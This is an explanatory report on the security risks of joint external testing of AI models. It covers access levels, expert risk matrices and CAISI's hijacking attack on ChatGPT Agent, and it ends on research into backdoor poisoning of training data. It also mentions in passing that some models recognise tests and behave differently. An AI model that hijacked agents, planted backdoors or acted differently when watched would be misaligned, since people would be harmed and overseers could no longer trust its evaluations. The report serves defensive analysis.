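# Access Risks in Joint Testing of AI Models

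## What joint testing is and what testers are given

AI developers test their models to learn what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. In joint testing, two or more organisations test the same model together, and at least one of them did not build it. The host is the party that gives access to its model or systems, usually the developer. The tester is the outside party, which may be a government institute, a company, a nonprofit or a university group. The tester needs access to things the host normally keeps closed, such as an unreleased model, and often brings secrets of its own, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. Either party can steal or misuse what it receives, or leave it exposed to others. Whether this danger grows as cooperation deepens, from writing test questions together to working inside the developer's own network, depends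 on what the parties share.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined person can make it do. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without anyone's permission. The evaluation gives the model a set of tasks and scores its answers by a rule. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and it allows models to be compared. Software sends each task to the model, records the reply and applies the rule. If a task calls for tools, the software also supplies a browser or a command line, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the program under test from reaching anything outside it. All this runs on somebody's servers, and the software needs credentials (keys and passwords) to reach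 the model. The results include both scores and transcripts of everything the model wrote, including any dangerous answers.

Different thieves would want different materials. A rival developer might want the weights. A developer worried about its score might want the tasks, since a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. Stolen credentials let an outsider use the model in the tester's name. Transcripts from a test on biological weapons are valuable even to someone without access to the model.

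### Who tests whom

Developers do much of the testing of their own models. Outside testers include a small office in the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By October, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The testing described below took place while it was called CAISI.

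Five developers have agreements with CAISI, a centre within NIST, the national standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, partners since 2024, renegotiated theirs around the same time. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models not yet released to the public. The companies' contributions vary a good deal. According to Rozen and Godoy, in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*, Google DeepMind promised access to its proprietary models and data, while Anthropic had given CAISI released and unreleased models along with documentation of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and workflows but named no model.

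All of this is voluntary, and in May the centre still had no permanent basis in law. The five agreements appear to remain in force, but it has become hard to tell how much testing happens under them. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described an office that had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. In August the White House finalised a separate federal framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).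 It had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks better and to help developers strengthen their systems. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* sets out the company's agreements with AISI and the American centre. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also signed with AISI, but Microsoft's announcement covers only Microsoft, and NIST's covers only agreements with the American centre.

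AISI's access to American models has depended partly on the US government. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, and that a British official confirmed the request. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then reversed itself, if the Telegraph's report of 11 October is right. According to that report, as relayed in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers may again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

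The two institutes have also tested models together. In December 2024, when both were still called the AI Safety Institute, they published a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses a joint exercise by the two institutes as its example of collaboration, in which parties pursue a goal jointly. It contrasts this with coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and then work towards it separately. National institutes in several countries also work on common testing methods through a network now called the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

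Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models. They have no official standing, and developers can limit their access or not use them at all. Time is often the tightest limit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that Apollo and the British institute had a week or less to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

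### Five forms of cooperation

These parties cooperate in roughly five ways, ordered below by how close the tester comes to the host's own systems, starting with the most distant.

The shallowest form of joint testing is writing a benchmark together. Partners share questions, reference answers and scoring rules, but nobody has to give the others access to a model. MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds testing tools, has a family of safety and security benchmarks called AILuminate. Microsoft and institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore are working to extend it to more languages and cultures. Even this kind of work can involve secrets, because each partner knows the questions that the others hope to keep out of training data, and a good question about a nerve agent may reveal some of what the specialists who wrote it know. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of chemical, biological,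 radiological and nuclear abilities involve national-security information that could leak to a partner.

A second form is sharing evaluation software. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are open-source programs for running tests, and partners who use the same program can more easily repeat each other's work. Each partner runs the shared code on its own machines, close to its own credentials. Unlike a list of questions, code can take actions on those machines. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues include among the risks a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure, which is a hidden change that lets someone in later. Microsoft's plan to develop frameworks, datasets and workflows with CAISI belongs mostly to these first two forms.

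In the third form, the tester queries a model remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The tester receives a key and the model's answers, while the weights stay on the host's servers. The host also receives every question the tester asks. If the tester can query only the version on public sale, filters may hide what the model can do, and request limits may keep the tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

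Testers therefore ask for a fourth form of access, to unreleased models or models without their safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and surround it with classifiers, programs that screen its inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST; evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and the agreements provide for testing in classified environments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the British institute was given for its work on biological misuse in 2025: helpful-only models, non-public prototypes of safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off selected protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious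 accounts. Testers with this access have a more dangerous tool than any ordinary customer has, and they know a good deal about its usual defences.

In the fifth form, the tester works inside the developer's systems, with an account on its network or a desk in its offices. The tester may then be able to access internal code, documents and the servers that hold the weights. The embedded evaluator, an outsider with nearly the same access as an employee, is the most extreme case.

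This order reflects how much access testers get to the host, and the potential for harm may not follow it. A jointly written test on pathogens could do more damage in the wrong hands than a month of access to the systems of a firm whose model can do very little.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A second scale measures how much access a tester has to the model itself. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. The internals might be log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text, or activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. White-box access covers everything, including gradients, which show how small changes to the model would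 alter its output. In the fullest sense, it includes the weights and documentation. Charnock and colleagues use a somewhat weaker sense, because a developer can offer activations and gradients through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term concretely. To make it more specific, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine depth of access with information and time.

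| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; versions from during training; helpful-only versions; the model's written reasoning; classifiers on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; main facts about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
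| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds settings for tools and operation; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the tester defines, full access to classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; thresholds of safety filters; rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the test |

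Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three standards in the Code: current best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. According to public documents as of January 2026, outside testers had received parts of AL2 access, but none had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. Testers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week, well short of the 20 business days that even AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies may give more access than they disclose.

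The case for deeper access is that black-box testing misses things. Testers cannot try every input, so the result depends heavily on which prompts they think of, and the method has proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer answers, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training conceals. But testers also learn more from these tools about how the host built the model. They may be able to work out parts of its architecture from log-probabilities, and perhaps recover some of its parameters with activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks, and think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. They based this judgement on literature and expert discussion and did not test any attacks.

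Helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers sit at AL1, the lowest level, because the tester still sees only outputs. Yet the same authors give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, which requires no gradients. Most of the risk of misuse may therefore already be present at AL1, whereas the risk of model theft plausibly rises with each level. Anyone who says that deeper access is riskier has to specify whether they mean theft or misuse.

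### Four directions of harm

The most familiar worry is that a tester will harm the host by copying the model, using it in forbidden ways, or passing the host's secrets to a competitor. A tester may also do harm unintentionally, for example by working for several developers in turn and carrying know-how from one to the next.

The host can also harm the tester. It can collect the secret questions and train on them, which spoils the test for every later model. It could also provide a different model from the one it plans to sell, and a tester who sees only outputs would struggle to prove it. The two models may also differ without any deception, since a model may change a good deal in the weeks before release. If the parties share software, the host, like any other party, could hide something in it.

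One tester can harm another even when the host has done nothing wrong. Two institutes in a shared workspace may each be able to read the other's confidential tasks or tamper with code that both will run. Even allies think about what happens to a model once a partner has it. The American request of September 2026 was meant to ensure that models were secure before Britain received them.

Finally, an outsider can get in through any of the parties and has good reason to pick the one with the weakest defences, so the risk depends on the number of parties as well as the depth of their access. Suppose five organisations hold the same secret, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year (the figure is invented). The chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. This is only a rough illustration, because real breaches are not independent, particularly if all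 five organisations run the same software.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, for example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user and can act on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product.

CAISI found two previously unreported security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, the team combined them with agent hijacking, an attack that diverts an AI agent from its user's task to the attacker's. The combined attack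 succeeded about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These details come from OpenAI, which does not give the number of attempts behind the 50%. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's research with the British institute had led to concrete security improvements at both companies, but it referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. The figures therefore rest on OpenAI's word. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own product's failure, though perhaps some reason to stress the quick repair.

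OpenAI's account mentions no transfer of weights or access to the model's internals. On the first scale, the exercise began in the fourth form, with an unreleased product, and continued with one that was already public. Even so, a few government employees for a time had a working method for taking over other people's sessions in a publicly available product. They had developed it themselves with the help of what they learned from early access, and testers keep such knowledge even after a host closes their accounts.

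In this case the repair presumably made the attack worthless, so the danger lasted from the discovery until the fix. Other findings may stay useful to attackers for longer. In the same period the British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, which is slower than patching a flaw in a web product. According to OpenAI, some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find without the institute's access and expertise. That is a good argument for giving testers such access, but it also means that anyone who stole the institute's notes before the repairs were complete would have learned of failures they would have struggled to find alone.

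## What policy analysis and expert ratings say

The clearest argument that closer cooperation brings more danger comes from work on states that distrust each other. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical AI safety research geopolitical rivals, chiefly the United States and China, could do together without revealing too much. Their discussion of joint testing is only a few sentences long, but it makes this argument in full. A year later, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access to a model. Both groups relied on reasoning and expert opinion, and neither attacked a system or counted breaches. Their conclusions may well be right, and readers can at least check them for consistency.

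### Four risks and four kinds of shared work

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that joint safety research poses to a state. The research may advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones, because methods that make a model safer sometimes also make it more capable. It may help a rival catch up. It may force a state to reveal secrets unrelated to how AI works. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI system could do to it. Finally, a malicious partner may exploit the joint work by hiding a backdoor in a shared system or misusing resources lent for the project.

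They assess these risks in four areas of work. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practice. Infrastructure is the hardware and software used for safety research, from computing clusters to programs for running tests. Evaluations include benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. In an appendix, they rate each area for each risk.

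| Area of work | Advances AI capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

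Verification and protocols do best because partners can largely work with what they all already know. A verification method confirms or refutes a stated claim and need not uncover anything new. People who write protocols record existing practice without accessing an AI system. Infrastructure is harder because it serves many purposes. A computing cluster lent for safety research could also be used to build something harmful, and partners who build on a state's existing facilities may have to learn how those facilities work. Evaluations are also harder because testers need specialist knowledge to judge a model on weapons or hacking, and because some testing techniques can also draw out more of a model's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues add that rivals need not avoid working together on infrastructure or evaluations.

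The ratings range only from minimal to moderate. Surprisingly, evaluations get the same rating for deliberate harm by a partner as verification, which the authors recommend as a suitable area for rivals. Evaluations are in the harder half of the table because of what partners might learn from each other, not because a partner might sabotage or steal something.

### From writing questions to opening the model

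Bucknall and colleagues say that the opportunity for deliberate harm when cooperating on evaluations depends largely on the form of cooperation. Developing benchmarks or other test datasets together "seems to confer limited risk". More involved joint testing may require a host to give its partners privileged access to the model and the systems that run the test, and a partner could compromise either. The researchers compare only these two forms of cooperation and do not claim that risk rises steadily across the forms in between.

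They also don't explain why privileged access should be more dangerous, presumably because it seemed obvious. But the conclusion requires several steps, and some are much more certain than others.

Testing a model together exposes more than writing test questions together. Besides the questions, partners need the model or a connection to it, credentials, software that runs the tasks, and somewhere to keep the transcripts. These give an attacker more ways in, since a dishonest tester, or a thief who has broken into an honest tester's office, can try every account, network connection and shared program. Tampering with a question can spoil a score, but tampering with the program that runs the test may let an attacker reach whatever that machine can reach.

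Misuse may also be harder to detect when partners test a model's safeguards than when they write questions together. Each partner can read a jointly written question before using it. But a safeguard tester sends large numbers of harmful requests and looks for ways around the filters, as an attacker would, and the host may not be able to tell the two apart from its logs. Finally, some damage outlasts the project. A partner can delete a bad question, but nobody can recall copied weights, and a backdoor can keep working after the host has closed every account.

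Let pᵢ be the chance that somebody compromises asset i during a project, and Lᵢ the loss if they do. The expected loss from the project is the sum of pᵢLᵢ over all the assets the partners expose. Exposing another asset adds a term that cannot be negative, so expected loss rises with the number of exposed assets, provided that the other terms stay the same.

Tests also lower risks. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, it found a way to take over users' sessions, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Giving outsiders no access before release may look safest, but Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders then cannot detect a dangerous ability before release, and the company may make a worse decision about whether to release the model. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not set out to investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area. Their claim therefore covers only the new risks that testing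 creates, and leaves open whether a deeper test makes the world more dangerous on balance.

The step about detection is the weakest, and Bucknall and colleagues themselves undercut it. In the appendix, they concede that a rival with access to a model would have more opportunities to do harm, but they consider it unlikely, without giving a reason, that this would go completely undetected. They also argue that when everyone works on shared infrastructure, each party can more easily notice what a rival is doing with it. If that is right, closer cooperation sometimes makes misuse easier to spot. Late detection does little to help a host whose weights somebody has already copied, but it would help considerably against a tester who means to misuse the model over several weeks.

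Bucknall and colleagues rely on argument for all of these claims. Their only data concern how often American AI safety researchers write papers with colleagues abroad. They report no attempted attacks, breach counts or survey, and the labels in the appendix are the judgement of 22 authors from universities and policy institutes. This is normal for a conceptual paper, but the sentence about privileged access is therefore a plausible hypothesis from informed people, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding.

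### Backdoors in shared tools

Bucknall and colleagues describe two ways that joint work could introduce backdoors. A collaborator could plant one in shared infrastructure, or a state that helps build a verification tool could plant one in the tool and later use it to feign compliance with an agreement. They think the difficulty of doing this undetected varies greatly with the mechanism. They propose developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

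Evaluation software is exposed to both dangers because it runs on the partners' machines and produces results that governments or companies may act on. A backdoor could give an intruder access to those machines or secretly change a failed test to a pass. Changing the result would require no access to anyone's model.

Bucknall and colleagues think programs such as Inspect and Moonshot probably do not reveal sensitive national information. They also expect cooperation on evaluation software to help a rival less than shared evaluation methods would. Both judgments concern what partners learn from each other and do not address tampering, which can happen even in a program that contains no secrets.

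### Elicitation as a separate leak

Explaining how a test works can also be risky, even without access to a model. A government institute that knows better elicitation techniques than its partner may give them away in the explanation. These techniques draw out a model's best performance, and testers use them because a careless test could make a dangerous model look harmless. The same techniques can improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks. Testers find the instruction valuable, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

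A good test of a dangerous ability can also leak a way to measure progress to anyone trying to build a system with that ability. This applies to benchmarks as much as to joint tests.

The judgement that benchmarks carry "limited risk" applies only to deliberate harm by a partner. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk that evaluations will expose sensitive knowledge as moderate, and they advise choosing the subject carefully. Rivals could jointly test whether a model produces false or biased content, and avoid tests on weapons and hacking. On this view, the topic of a test may matter more than how deeply the partners access each other's systems.

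### How the RUSI taskforce reached its ratings

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the risks of each type of access separately. They consulted 39 experts through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and some individual consultations. The participants included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts from government, civil society and companies, including frontier AI developers. The group developed a matrix of access types and risks during the workshops, with requests for comments between sessions, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

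Google supported the project and is also a host. A host that would rather not open its models could use a list of the dangers to justify restricting access. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want to make access secure so that there can be more of it. If the sponsorship biased the ratings, it is hard to tell in which direction.

The scope of the ratings is a bigger problem. The taskforce considered only closed models, and only access by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It left out government testers, who are central to Bucknall and colleagues' argument. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a later commentary, also separates access by governments from access by independent evaluators, and notes that AI labs have treated the two differently. Applying the ratings to CAISI or the British institute is therefore extrapolation. A government institute may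 have better-guarded premises than a small nonprofit, but it also belongs to a state with its own interests, and a foreign intelligence service may try harder to break into it. The ratings don't help in weighing these factors against each other.

Hurel and colleagues also exclude harm that a tested model causes by pursuing aims its developer never intended. They describe this possibility but limit their analysis to what people do, deliberately or by mistake.

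### Seven risks and one outcome

The taskforce sorted the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor or removing its safety controls.
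- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, without altering it.
- Accidental exposure: someone leaves sensitive material where outsiders can find it.
- Credential compromise: someone steals the tester's keys or passwords.
- Access persistence: an account or connection stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, refers to an outcome in which someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm, such as a cyberattack. Weaponisation still has its own column in the matrix beside the seven risks, so a jailbreak that leads to a cyberattack belongs in two places.

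The label HIGH means that the access type is a primary mechanism of the threat and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means that the access meaningfully helps but is not the main mechanism. LOW means that it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

Under these definitions, a label records how much a type of access contributes to a type of threat. It doesn't measure how often the threat occurs or how bad the result would be, which is what people usually mean by a high risk. Hurel and colleagues still call the labels "severity levels", but two cells marked HIGH can stand for very different amounts of harm. One might concern a backdoor that affects every later user of a model, while the other concerns a folder of test results that somebody left unprotected.

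### What the matrix contains

The taskforce rated six types of access according to its summary, and seven according to the chapter on the matrix. The matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data, which an earlier table combines. The eight types are querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, configuration (the model's standing instructions and settings), training data, evaluation data and results, the tools and connections around the model, and the computing infrastructure it runs on.

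The matrix has eight rows and eight columns. Of its 64 cells, 17 are marked not applicable, 13 are rated HIGH, 26 MED and 8 LOW. The table below shows half of the matrix, with the AL1 to AL3 access levels that the taskforce adopted from Charnock and colleagues.

| Risk | Querying the model (AL1–AL2) | Write access to internals (AL2–AL3) | Evaluation data and results (AL1–AL2) | Computing infrastructure (AL2–AL3) |
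|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED | MED | n/a | MED |
| Capability reconstruction | LOW | n/a | MED | LOW |
| Model manipulation | n/a | HIGH | LOW | MED |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | HIGH | HIGH | MED | LOW |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | MED | HIGH | LOW | MED |
| Accidental exposure | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED |
| Credential compromise | MED | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Access persistence | MED | HIGH | n/a | HIGH |

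Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk. They rate write access as the riskiest, since a person who can change a model's internals can tamper with its behaviour directly, and querying and evaluation data as the least risky overall. They note that even black-box querying may allow some distillation. They also stress that stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other threat worse.

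They do not explain how they combined each row of labels into an overall ranking. One crude method is to score HIGH as 3, MED as 2 and LOW as 1, although the gap between LOW and MED may not equal the gap between MED and HIGH. Write access then scores highest on both total (18) and average per rated cell (2.6). Querying totals 13 and averages 1.86, and evaluation data total 11 and average 1.83. Configuration, which has no HIGH ratings, scores below both of these supposedly safest types, with a total of 9 and a slightly lower average of 1.8. The finding about write access looks robust, but the one about the safest types depends on an unstated rule.

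### Where the ratings support the claim

Half of the rows in the matrix cover access at the AL1 and AL2 levels (querying, configuration, evaluation data, and the tools around the model). The other half cover deeper access, at AL2 and AL3 (reading and changing internals, training data, and computing infrastructure). Ten of the 13 HIGH labels are in the deeper half, where they make up 37% of rated cells (10 of 27), compared with 15% (3 of 20) in the shallower half. This supports the view that deeper access is riskier about as strongly as a table of opinions could be expected to.

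The taskforce rated both write access and computing infrastructure HIGH for access persistence. For write access, its concern is persistent unauthorised changes. It considers infrastructure access the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Bucknall and colleagues left these steps about detection and lasting damage out of their argument. The taskforce, a separate group of experts, supplies them, though also as judgement.

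The correspondence is not exact, because Bucknall and colleagues were thinking of the systems on which partners run a test, whereas the infrastructure row in the matrix concerns the servers on which the developer trains and runs its model. A joint test can use shared testing systems without giving the tester access to those servers, for example when the tester sends questions from its own office through an API.

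### Where the ratings complicate it

Evaluation data pose the most obvious problem. They are the closest thing in the matrix to a shared benchmark, and they are among the shallow types of access, yet the taskforce rated them HIGH for accidental exposure. The taskforce defines HIGH to mean that access to the data is a primary mechanism by which they leak, which is nearly true by definition, since nobody can leak a file they never had. Still, the rating draws attention to a danger that Bucknall and colleagues hardly consider. They worry about what a rival learns or does on purpose, but a loyal partner can also expose a file by accident, for example by leaving it on an open server.

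The access risk depends on what the data contain. The taskforce was considering the developer's own test results, its findings from attacks on the model and its list of likely threats. Someone could learn from these where the model is weak and how it is defended, which they could not learn from a list of questions. A jointly written benchmark might therefore deserve a lower rating than the matrix gives to evaluation data. But partners who write a benchmark usually run it afterwards and compare results, and then "limited risk" no longer clearly applies.

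Jailbreaks completely contradict the claim. The taskforce rated them HIGH for querying, MED for reading the model's internals and LOW for access to computing infrastructure. An attacker needs only a prompt to get past a model's safeguards, and access to the infrastructure adds little. The tools and connections around a model are another exception. They belong to the shallower half of the matrix, yet they are rated HIGH for access persistence, because a backdoor in a connected tool could give an attacker a lasting way in. This supports the remarks by Bucknall and colleagues about shared infrastructure, but it also means that a scale based on depth of access to the model can miss a serious vulnerability in the systems connected to it.

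Hurel and colleagues also point out that an attacker can chain types of access together. Someone might use a low-rated type to explore a system, steal a credential and go on to something more valuable. The rating for a shallow type of access can therefore understate the danger when the host has not sealed it off from the deeper types.

The taskforce grouped two kinds of write access in one row, rated HIGH: fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues allow at AL2, and rewriting a model's weights directly. A tester who fine-tunes a private copy through an API changes nothing for anybody else, while one who can alter the copy that the host is about to release could affect every customer. Hurel and colleagues' own definition of manipulation, a lasting change that affects all subsequent users, fits the altered release but not the private copy.

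Differences in how the access levels are defined probably explain much of the apparent disagreement between Charnock and colleagues and the taskforce. Charnock and colleagues accept that AL2 brings more serious security risks than black-box querying, but think safeguards can probably contain them. The worst row in the taskforce's matrix starts at AL2. However, the taskforce describes AL3 as full access to the weights, whereas Charnock and colleagues let the host keep the weights on its own servers even at AL3.

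Even if deeper access is riskier in all the ways the matrix suggests, hosts shouldn't necessarily offer less of it. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event held on 12 May 2026, reports that participants no longer considered older forms of access adequate for advanced models. Tests that rely mainly on an API have become less informative, partly because some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Although the participants worried about deep access, they thought that testers may need to see a model's raw written reasoning and its internal representations.

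### How much evidence stands behind a label

Hurel and colleagues meant readers to judge the strength of the evidence by the citations in each cell of their matrix. Only 16 of the 47 rated cells have a citation, including 5 of the 13 rated HIGH. There are none in the rows for evaluation data and computing infrastructure or in the columns for stolen credentials and lingering access. Much of the matrix's support for a link between joint testing and compromised infrastructure comes from these uncited cells, so on this point the matrix, like the work of Bucknall and colleagues, provides expert opinion.

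The taskforce illustrates each category with a recent incident, but says these incidents need not involve outside evaluators. Only one, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, began with a model that the developer had given to approved outside researchers.

Some of the labels are also hard to reconcile. Hurel and colleagues write that stolen credentials and lingering access amplify threats across every type of access, but they mark 4 of the 16 cells in those two columns as not applicable. One of the four is the cell for stolen credentials and access to a model's tools, although an earlier table lists authentication tokens among the things a tester may receive with those tools and names stolen credentials as a risk. For evaluation data, they give the same reason, word for word, for two different risks but rate one MED and the other LOW. These inconsistencies suggest that a difference of one step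 between two cells means little, though they don't make the matrix useless.

The ratings also don't show how far the experts agreed, because each cell holds a single label with no record of votes or the spread of opinion. A MED could mean that all 39 people thought the risk moderate, or that some thought it trivial and others grave. RUSI says that telling existing threats from potential ones was a major challenge for the group. The labels don't separate the two either, so a threat that criminals carry out regularly can get the same label as one that nobody has ever carried out.

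The total risk from each type of access also depends on how many tests use it. Suppose that 1 in 100 tests with query access leads to a leak, and 1 in 20 tests with write access (both figures are invented). A developer that arranges 200 tests with query access and two with write access should expect two leaks from query access and 0.1 from write access. Query access would cause nearly all the leaks, even though each test with write access would be five times as likely to cause one. The taskforce had no such rates, and it did not consider what happens when several testers share the work or what a host might do to a tester.

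An older matrix also links greater access to greater risk. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) mapped risks against levels of access to AI models, from fully closed models, through several kinds of API and downloads, to fully open ones. The Institute for Security and Technology published the study and based it on a working group, a survey and interviews. CyberScoop reported that the rating for malicious use rose from low-medium for access through a modular API to the highest level for fully open models. The risk that AI would entrench existing social biases, however, went up and down as access grew. But the study is about releasing models to the public, and a developer can't take back published weights the way it can close a tester's account.

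The three sources are also not independent confirmations. Robert Trager co-wrote the 2025 paper on rivals, and Markus Anderljung contributed to the 2023 matrix. The RUSI taskforce thanks both of them for their contributions. Such overlap is normal in a small field and not improper, but people who attend the same workshops tend to share assumptions as well as knowledge.

Hurel and colleagues call their risk ratings indicative and expect some to change with the context. They ask developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats occur and which controls work. They also list controls for each risk, from automatic expiry of passwords to protected hardware, but they do not rate the risks again with those controls in place. The matrix therefore does not show how much of the danger of write access would remain after a host took the recommended precautions.

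## Experiments on what each kind of access allows

Hurel and colleagues rated most of the threats in their matrix by judgement, but researchers have tried several of them in the laboratory. Typically a team takes one kind of access, such as the ability to add documents to a model's training data, and measures how much it can steal or damage. None of these teams staged a joint test, in which a host would monitor the tester and a contract would restrict what the tester could do. Their results help to show what someone could do with the access, but not how often a real tester would try it and avoid being caught.

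### Data from a partner

A partner who only contributes data has no access to the model, which is probably the safest way to work together as long as the host doesn't train on the data. But hosts sometimes have good reason to train on what testers send them. For example, the British institute's vulnerability reports led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and a partner who supplies examples of harmful requests may well expect the host to use them for training too.

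In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad data a saboteur would need to plant a backdoor in a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the British institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that a saboteur must control a fixed share of the training text, say 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues instead used fixed numbers of documents, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned ones into each model's training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

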